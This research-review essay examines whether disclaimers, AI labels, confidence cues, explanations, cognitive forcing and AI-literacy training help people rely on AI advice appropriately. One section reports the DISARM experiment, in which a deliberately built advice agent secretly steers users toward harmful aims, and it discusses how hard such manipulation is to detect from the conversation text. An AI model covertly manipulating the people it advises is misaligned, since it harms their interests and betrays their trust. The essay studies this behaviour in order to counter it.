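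Peters and Scharlau cite two studies from 2024 with different results. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change users' attitudes to what a chatbot told them. Bo and colleagues found that disclaimers reduced over-reliance among people using a chatbot to learn. Peters and Scharlau suggest that the second disclaimer may have worked because it stayed visible throughout the conversation. That is plausible, but the results could also differ because the first study measured attitudes and the second measured reliance. Over-reliance could also have fallen only because users became less willing to accept any of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong.

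A warning can also change people's attitudes to AI without changing how much they rely on it. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims an AI had generated. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed.

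After reading a warning, a user has to doubt a particular answer and then check it before rejecting it. Most experiments record only whether people relied on the answer. When a disclaimer has no effect, the researcher usually can't tell whether users ignored it, felt doubtful but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each failure would need a different remedy. A bolder notice might help users who overlooked the disclaimer, but it wouldn't help those who checked the answer and still couldn't see what was wrong.

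### Labels saying that content is AI-made

A label on AI-generated text or images discloses where the content came from, but not whether it is true. Readers may still treat the label as a warning. Governments increasingly require such disclosure. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and the EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to identify AI-generated content.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI labels make content seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this effect in a survey experiment on a large probability sample of UK adults. Earlier experiments had found the same when the labelled and unlabelled texts were identical. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. In that experiment, 1,601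 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The labels also had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds or whether they meant to share the message.

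In the American study, nearly everyone took in the disclosure, but it had no apparent effect. One possible reason is that the message consisted of arguments, which readers could judge for themselves whoever had written them. Readers of a news report have to take its facts on trust, so its origin may matter more. The two studies also differed in country and wording, and neither tested this explanation.

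Labels that lower the perceived accuracy of content can do so for true and false content alike. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted labelled headlines less even when the headlines were true. They had assumed that an AI wrote the whole text. This added scepticism protects readers from false AI-made stories but also makes them doubt true ones. If readers come to expect labels on AI-made content, they may also put more faith in false content that has no label. Some experiments cannot detect these harms. For example, the same paper notes that one study of image labels used only misleading AI-generated images, so it could not show how labels would affect harmless ones.

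The same label can also raise trust in one kind of content and lower it in another. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, studied 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. The students looked at replies by AI accounts on social media and at news posts illustrated with AI-generated images. A simple label increased their trust in the AI accounts but reduced their trust in the news posts and their willingness to share them. A more detailed label slightly reduced trust in the accounts and strongly reduced sharing of the news. With about 20 students in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Half of the news texts were real and half fake, but a fall in overall trust in the news does not show whether students became better at telling the two apart.

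None of these experiments shows that labels make people's judgements more accurate. They measured how accurate content seemed, how much people trusted it and whether they would share it. A label that raised equal doubt about true and false content could change all three without making readers any better at telling true from false.

### Exposing a manipulative agent

Some disclosures tell users what a system is trying to achieve. An AI agent that pursues a hidden aim can give advice that harms the user without making a mistake in the ordinary sense, so a warning about errors would not cover this harm.

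Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an agent that gave advice while secretly trying to steer users towards a harmful end. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Each of the 488 participants chose a topic and asked the agent for advice. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the agent's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. Because DISARM combines a general warning with case-specific cues, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

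Participants rated how true a statement on their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the agent was steering them in the ordinary chat window, and 3.3 points with DISARM. DISARM had a much larger effect than any plain disclaimer has had, and the effect was on what people came to believe rather than what they thought of the agent.

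Opinions of the agent fell sharply too. The researchers express the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large):

| Rating after the conversation | Effect of DISARM (d) |
|---|---|
| The agent was ethical | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | −0.84 |
| It was reliable | −0.78 |
| Its advice was biased | +0.67 |
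| It was capable | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | −0.52 |

Participants' plans to act on the advice changed less than their views of the agent's character. Smith and colleagues describe this pattern but did not test the difference between the effects. If the pattern holds, some people concluded that the agent was unethical and still intended to take some of its advice. That isn't necessarily irrational, since a manipulative adviser can make a good suggestion. The study also measured only whether participants intended to act on the advice, not whether they did.

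DISARM users carried on without resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They argued with the substance of what the agent had said in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%, although the interface repeatedly named those motives.

DISARM could have worked by making people reject everything the agent proposed, or by helping them reject only the manipulative parts. The study can't show which, because every participant talked to an agent with a harmful aim, so it didn't test whether DISARM would also make people distrust an honest one. There were signs that distrust could spread to other AI assistants. After the researchers revealed the agent's hidden aim to everyone, participants in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had used DISARM.

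The tags also drew on better information than any real product could use today. Smith and colleagues took them from the agent's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. When they tried to detect tactics from the text of the conversation, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. An interface that relied on such a detector would often flag honest replies and miss manipulative ones, and nobody has yet measured how users would respond to such unreliable warnings.

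## Do warnings about a particular answer work better than general ones?

Warnings about a particular answer can work better than general ones if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A general warning makes every answer seem less credible, whereas a case-specific cue, a signal about how far one particular output can be trusted, can lower the credibility of that output alone. When cues follow this pattern, users get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The cues must also catch errors that users would have missed, because flagging answers they already doubt adds little.

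A cue that doesn't track errors can be worse than no cue. In the earlier example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 two-choice cases, and a user gets 82 right with its help. Suppose the developer labels each answer "high confidence" or "low confidence". The user accepts every high-confidence answer. She ignores the low-confidence answers and works out those cases herself, getting 70% of them right.

| | Right answers with a high label | Wrong answers with a high label | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | Correct answers |
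|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | – | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | 82 |
| Label that tracks errors | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 94% | 51% | 1.53 | 85 |
| Label that is high on wrong answers | 62 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 93% | 93% | about 0 | 76 |

With the bad label, she does worse than if she had copied the AI every time. Before, she could use her own judgement to reject some wrong answers, but the high labels lead her to stop using it on nearly all of them.

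A confidence score can also be accurate on average but useless for judging a particular answer. If this AI displayed "80% confident" beside each of its 100 answers, the figure would be correct, but it would tell users no more than a single general disclosure would.

### A traffic light for physicians

A trial in Pakistan found that physicians reasoned better when they saw a rating of each piece of AI advice, although they also saw a general disclosure. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that they could choose to consult. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. All the physicians had been trained to use such chatbots. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model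 Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had examined whether wrong advice still harms diagnoses by physicians with that training.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which is a general disclosure. Each recommendation they saw also came with a numerical rating and a coloured light, which are case-specific cues. The rating was the average of three language models' confidence in the recommendation. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the trial under the same title, and the registration explains the colours. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average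 about 82% and produce a red light.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

The treatment group saw both cues and the control group saw neither, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Two more groups, each shown only one cue, would have made that possible. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since an overall accuracy figure could not help anyone identify the three flawed recommendations. But the general disclosure may have helped by making physicians warier of all the advice. Extra wariness does less harm when half the advice is wrong, as it was in this trial,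 than when nearly all of it is right. The main result is a single score for reasoning, so it doesn't show how often physicians followed right and wrong advice.

The light might work less well in a hospital. The university's registered plan was to take the ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that had given the advice. GPT-5.1 might well detect an error that the researchers had inserted into its answer, but it would be less likely to detect one of its own, and models trained on similar text may share some of its mistakes. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would be a harder test.

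### Uncertainty in words and numbers

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own answer, and the choice of words can have a very large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
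| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgements. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be random, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be due to chance. If people respond this strongly to a chatbot's wording, it matters a great deal whether the confident phrases accompany correct answers.

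Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested verbal uncertainty with 404 people who answered medical questions. Some could see answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When those answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. They also over-relied on it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal statements of uncertainty had less effect.

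The gain in accuracy may not mean that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since agreeing less often also raises accuracy if enough of the answers are wrong. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for designers, recommends first-person expressions of doubt to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users.

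A more recent experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues allows a closer look at discrimination. It divided 192 participants into four equal groups and showed them all the same eight answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each, and the last saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The final two columns below show discrimination and threshold, calculated from the researchers' estimates of how often people agreed with the AI.

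| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Steps of reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

None of the displays clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often people agreed with right answers and how often they agreed with wrong ones did not differ significantly across the groups. People who saw uncertain words in red agreed more often with both, so this case-specific cue mainly made them more willing to follow the AI. Participants' accuracy did not improve either, at 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

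The most likely reason is that the scores were poor guides to error. The researchers deliberately left them uncorrected to reflect what users might see in current products, and language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Some participants noticed that the displayed certainty did not always match the quality of the answer. The red highlighting had a further problem because it depended on the probability the model gave each word. A model can give "large" a low probability simply because "big" would also fit, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence.

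These results do not rule out a benefit from scores that track errors well. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and the questions were hard for people without medical training. Even a participant who reported checking carefully got only half of the answers right. A better score might have helped more, but participants would still have needed a way to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

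### Explanations as cues

An explanation can serve as a warning about a particular answer if it lets the user see where the AI went wrong. For example, a doctor might reject a diagnosis because the explanation relies on a symptom the patient doesn't have. But many users seem to treat any explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice, even when it is wrong. It also describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided.

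Professional knowledge doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the harm.

Explanations look more useful when they refer to evidence the user already has in front of them. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams alongside 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, the players on a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving their final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. Someone who always knew which AI teammate to copy would have scored 77.6%, so the players contributed knowledge that neither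 AI teammate had.

When the players and an AI system disagreed, which was when confidence scores were most needed, choosing between them by the system's score worked about as well as chance. On a question asking for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, which was right, with 87%. Different people had built the systems, so 93% from one did not necessarily mean more than 87% from the other.

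Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw an explanation that cited specific clues from the question. On one question, the first AI system gave the players' answer with 95% confidence, and the second gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second system's explanation because it quoted the question, and that system's answer was right.

However, the players paid more attention to quotations and similar wording than to coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, which were good predictors that an AI system was right. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correct answers and the players' choices. An irrelevant quotation could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing. Gor and colleagues also did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have helped partly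 because they were better or had easier questions.

Players most often changed an answer because the two AI systems agreed. This was usually a good reason, but when both systems made the same mistake, players gave up their own correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. The traffic light in the Lahore trial could fail in the same way.

Links to sources give users evidence they can check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a question-answering experiment that Kim and colleagues published in 2025. People relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources, and they were more confident in their own answers. The model did not explain how the sources supported its claims.

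### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs require people to think about a case before they can accept a system's advice, often by giving their own answer first. If their answer differs from the AI's, they have a reason to look again, even though the design adds no information about the quality of the advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea before chatbots were in common use. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In three "forcing" designs, the advice didn't appear immediately. Participants either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The other designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.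 One of these added a confidence score when the AI was unsure, but the score made no significant difference.

| | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right ingredient chosen across all cases | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the cases that the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It also didn't significantly improve performance across all cases. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that people followed about 72% of the right advice without forcing and 67% with it. By this rough calculation, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing probably made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong as well as more cautious. But right advice was three times as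 common as wrong advice, so following slightly less of it cancelled most of the benefit.

The extra thinking has drawbacks. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worse when it was wrong. A 30-second wait would add 20 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 40 scans. The benefit may also depend on the user. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, clearly improved at choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. Other people got better at spotting the ingredient to remove but did not improve significantly at making both choices.

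Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answers. The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' study always answered first. When they were wrong and one AI teammate agreed with them, they failed to adopt the other teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

In many experiments, participants answer a question, receive advice and then answer again. This sequence is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so these studies may underestimate over-reliance on chatbots in everyday life, where people often ask a question before they have formed a view.

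With longer AI outputs, what people are asked to think about seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions brought no further benefit and may have made things worse. Users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so designers who choose prompts by user preference could pick the less effective one.

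*AI Watchdog* describes a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants. Three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI advice introduced, and they failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The paper reports no earlier test of cognitive forcing against manipulation over a long chatbot conversation, where a user may have no single decision to make before the advice begins.

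## Does teaching people about AI improve their reliance on it?

Confidence scores and forced pauses help only in products that include them. AI literacy training, which teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them, could help with any system a person later uses. But the evidence that this training improves reliance is limited. Some researchers have tested lessons lasting only a few minutes, and a study of a 20-hour course for physicians had no untrained comparison group.

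### A four-minute lesson

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson on 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. They randomly assigned 19 students to the lesson group and 17 to a control group. Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT that described its strengths. The lesson group also read about how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, its limitations and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The lesson group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, and the control group spent 0.9 minutes.

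The students then worked on eight maths puzzles from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. With each puzzle they saw an answer from GPT-4o, including its working. Four of these answers were wrong. The students could either accept GPT-4o's answer or pick from four others.

| | Lesson group | Control group | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
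| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7 (−27 to +13) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% | +18 (+2 to +33) |

The lesson did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and it nearly doubled under-reliance. However, the confidence intervals, calculated here from the averages and spreads that Puppart and Aru report, are very wide. The lesson could have reduced over-reliance a great deal or increased it somewhat, so 36 students are too few to support a claim as firm as the paper's title.

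The rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for the lesson group and 0.7 for the control group, so the lesson may have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reading about ChatGPT's flaws could instead have put students off its answers in general, which would be a simpler explanation. Puppart and Aru thought this didn't fit, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well. But the data don't seem to rule it out. If the lesson had changed only students' threshold for accepting answers, over-reliance should have fallen to about 35%, given the rise in under-reliance. The observed rate was 48.7%, but 35% is within the margin of uncertainty.

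The experiment also made wariness look more harmful than it usually is. When a student refused ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed that answer from the list of choices, to stop students from refusing every answer and solving the puzzles alone. A student who refused a right answer to work it out herself therefore counted as under-relying, and she couldn't choose the right answer even if she found it. Someone using a chatbot at home could do the same and lose only a few minutes. The control group had read only about ChatGPT's strengths, which may have made those students unusually willing to accept its answers.

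Many students missed errors that a careful reading would have exposed. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes therefore does little to help a student who can't solve the puzzle.

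It is unclear how much students learned from the lesson. Afterwards, the lesson group felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. The students may have known about the limitations already. Puppart and Aru asked students what they felt they had learned but didn't test them, so it is hard to tell whether the lesson failed to teach them or whether they learned from it but didn't change their behaviour.

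The lesson didn't make students slower to decide either. Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking because students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them. But students who spent longer on the right answers also accepted fewer of those, so these results are weak support for the idea that slower thinking improves people's judgment.

Earlier experiments with short texts had more encouraging results than the Estonian one. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short text reduced over-reliance when it warned that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Like the more successful disclosures, that text named a condition in which the system fails. However, people may treat the simulated systems common in such research differently from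 ChatGPT.

A short text can also make people rely on AI more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the protocol for a study of programmers, describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. Delegating more was sensible there because the AI improved people's performance on average. The same change could be harmful with a worse system, and an experiment in which nearly all the advice is good can't detect that harm.

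### A two-hour workshop

A longer lesson with practical exercises did change how younger pupils used a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers as a class, then worked in small groups. Each group predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

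Two days later, all the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. The problems were on paper, so nobody could paste them into the chat. Each came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the six prompts left out information needed to solve the problem. The researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | Control |
|---|---|---|
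| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% (difference not significant) |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The completeness of the prompt affected these judgements more among pupils who took the workshop, which Clerc and colleagues take as a sign that those pupils were judging more accurately.

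Pupils answered a questionnaire about AI before and after the workshop, and their ratings of trust, usefulness and other qualities did not change reliably. Their scores also did not predict how well they did on the science problems (the correlation was 0.01). The workshop seems to have changed how pupils used AI without making them more sceptical of it, unlike some warnings, which make people more sceptical without changing what they do.

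It is unclear whether the workshop made pupils more discerning. Clerc and colleagues calculated a d′ for how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones. It was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the control group, but the difference was not significant. Workshop pupils may just have become readier to reject any prompt they were offered. If so, the extra wariness did little harm, because they could replace a complete prompt with their own without getting worse final answers, whereas control pupils who did this tended to do worse. Workshop pupils could also accept a poor prompt and then make up for it with a follow-up question. The Estonian students couldn't question ChatGPT further because they only had a screenshot.

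The study's main weakness is that the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability, which the researchers didn't measure. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which could have made the workshop group's results look better or worse than they should. The statistical analysis also treats pupils as independent, although classmates share teachers and lessons. This makes the results look more certain than they are, which matters most for the final scores, where the difference was small and only just significant. The gap in follow-up questions is much larger, but it covers only pupils who had accepted an incomplete prompt, and the workshop affected which pupils did so.

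The French and Estonian studies differ in so many ways that their results do not contradict each other:

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 students aged 18–19 | 116 pupils aged about 13–15 |
| Assignment | Random | By class timetable |
| Teaching | About four minutes of reading | Two hours, with group exercises |
| Task | Accept or refuse a fixed answer to a maths puzzle | Use a live chatbot on science problems |
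| Timing | Immediately after the lesson | Two days after the workshop |
| Main measures | Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected | Prompts accepted, answers judged, follow-up questions asked |

The most obvious explanation is that two hours of teaching achieves more than four minutes, though younger pupils may also have had more to learn about chatbots. But the content of the teaching and the choice of measures probably matter at least as much. The French pupils were tested on the same skills they had practised, judging prompts and asking follow-up questions, although the science problems were new to them. Clerc and colleagues didn't report how often pupils adopted a wrong answer or rejected a right one, and a pupil could ask twice as many follow-up questions and still believe a false answer. Since every workshop pupil received both explanations and exercises, the study also can't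 show which of the two helped.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A few hours of lessons at school may be too little to have much effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

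Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), defines the score, which covered the same parts of a physician's reasoning as in the traffic-light trial. Flawed advice also made first-choice diagnoses less accurate (76.1%, compared with 90.5%). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger than average among those who read the flawed advice.

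The trial shows that physicians with substantial training still perform worse when the AI's advice is wrong. It can't show whether, or by how much, the training reduced this effect, because every physician in the trial had taken the course. The traffic-light trial, which the same university ran later, has the same limitation because it also enrolled only physicians with AI training.

The 14 points may not all be due to automation bias either. Accepting a planted error can leave a physician worse off than working without ChatGPT, but a physician who notices the error and ignores it will probably also score below the control group, because she doesn't get the good advice that group received. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of help.

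A companion trial by the same university, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, estimated how much that help can raise physicians' scores. The researchers trained 60 physicians, then gave a random half of them a language model alongside conventional resources and the rest conventional resources only. Among the 58 who finished, physicians with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

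Only half of the recommendations in the first trial were flawed. If the physicians did as well as the control group on the other three cases, they lost about 28 points on each flawed case. Access to the model raised scores by almost exactly that much in the companion trial. The physicians could therefore have recognised and ignored every planted error and still have scored about as badly as they did, because they would have lost the model's help on those cases. It is more likely that some were misled and others were left without help. The two trials may also have used cases of different difficulty, so the match could be a coincidence.

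The companion trial also suggests that training doesn't guarantee people will use good advice. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they must have left some of its good advice unused. But copying it every time would not have been ideal either, since physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed.

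*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration for the companion trial, confirms that physicians in both groups were to take the course before the trial. The 27.5 points therefore measure the value of access to the model among trained physicians, and don't show what access would have done for untrained ones. The paper on the trial nevertheless concludes that its results underscore the need for AI education.

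An earlier American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 physicians by medical specialty and offers a possible comparison without training. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. The benefit in Lahore was much larger, but any of several other differences between the trials could explain that, even if the training had no effect. The American physicians without AI scored 74%, compared with 42.6% in Pakistan, so they had far less room to improve. The countries and the models also differed.

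### Do people who already know more about AI rely on it better?

Other researchers have compared people who already know more about AI with people who know less, rather than training anyone. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) gave programmers AI advice in an online experiment and varied whether it was good or bad. AI-literate programmers took less of both the good and the bad advice than others did, and the difference was greater for the bad advice. They seem to have been both more discerning and more wary.

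The study's protocol suggests how understanding AI might help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for code to read a data file that the AI can't see. The AI will guess the column names, and the code will fail if those names don't exist. A programmer who understands this knows to distrust the column names in particular and can fix the code by supplying the right ones, while one who doesn't may conclude that the AI is bad at programming. Psychologists call this second reaction correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. The researchers expected AI-literate programmers to be less prone to this bias, and so to reject the bad code and return more readily to good advice in the next task.

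Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, asked 432 undergraduates to predict the output of short Python programs with help from a chatbot that sometimes gave deliberately misleading suggestions. Students with more trust in the chatbot relied on it less appropriately, which suggests that they were worse at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones. This relationship depended on students' AI literacy and need for cognition. AI literacy therefore seems to matter for how trust affects reliance, but this does not by itself show that AI-literate students made better choices.

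Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who called themselves "extremely familiar". The less familiar clinicians therefore relied on the AI more, but this result doesn't show whether they followed more of its wrong recommendations.

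None of these comparisons can show what a course would do, because people who know about AI differ from other people in many ways. Suppose that strong programmers accept 20% of an AI's wrong suggestions and weak programmers accept 60%, and that knowing about AI makes no difference to either group. If 80% of AI-literate people are strong programmers, compared with 40% of everyone else, the AI-literate group will accept 28% of wrong suggestions and the others 44%. The 16-point gap would look like a benefit of AI literacy, but a course that taught AI literacy would not change how many wrong suggestions people accept. Researchers can adjust for programming skill if they measure it, but not for differences they haven't thought of.

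Caution can also lead people to learn about AI. A programmer who has lost an afternoon to column names that an AI system invented may become warier, and then read about why it happened. Giving the same reading to someone without her experience might not make them cautious.

Trust may not become steadily better calibrated as people learn more about AI. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) reports that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may over-rely on it. If this is right, a course that turns novices into moderately informed users would help, but their growing familiarity with AI afterward could undo some of the benefit. The same paper describes a study in which people with more general digital skill trusted medical AI more, while people with more knowledge of AI trusted it less. A questionnaire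 that combined the two kinds of knowledge could easily find no effect.

### What a decisive trial would need

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning people to a course on AI or an equally long course on something else, then giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The second course is needed because people who have just spent 20 hours with a teacher may try harder in the test regardless of what they learned. The Lahore researchers already have most of what they would need, including the course, the cases and a scoring method, but they lack an untrained group.

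The researchers would have to report separately how often each group followed right and wrong advice. They should also rotate the errors, so that the advice on each case is right for some participants and wrong for others. Otherwise, participants might respond differently to right and wrong advice only because some cases are harder. A few cases without AI would show how well each person does alone, which would separate the harm of being misled from the loss of help.

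Researchers also need to choose the proportion of wrong advice in a trial carefully. Half of the answers in the Estonian experiment were wrong, and at that rate extra wariness can do more good than harm. If the same students kept the same habits with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the lesson would lead them to reject about 16 more right answers in every 100 answers, and less than one more wrong answer. A course that did well in a trial with errors planted in half the cases might therefore make people's everyday decisions worse.

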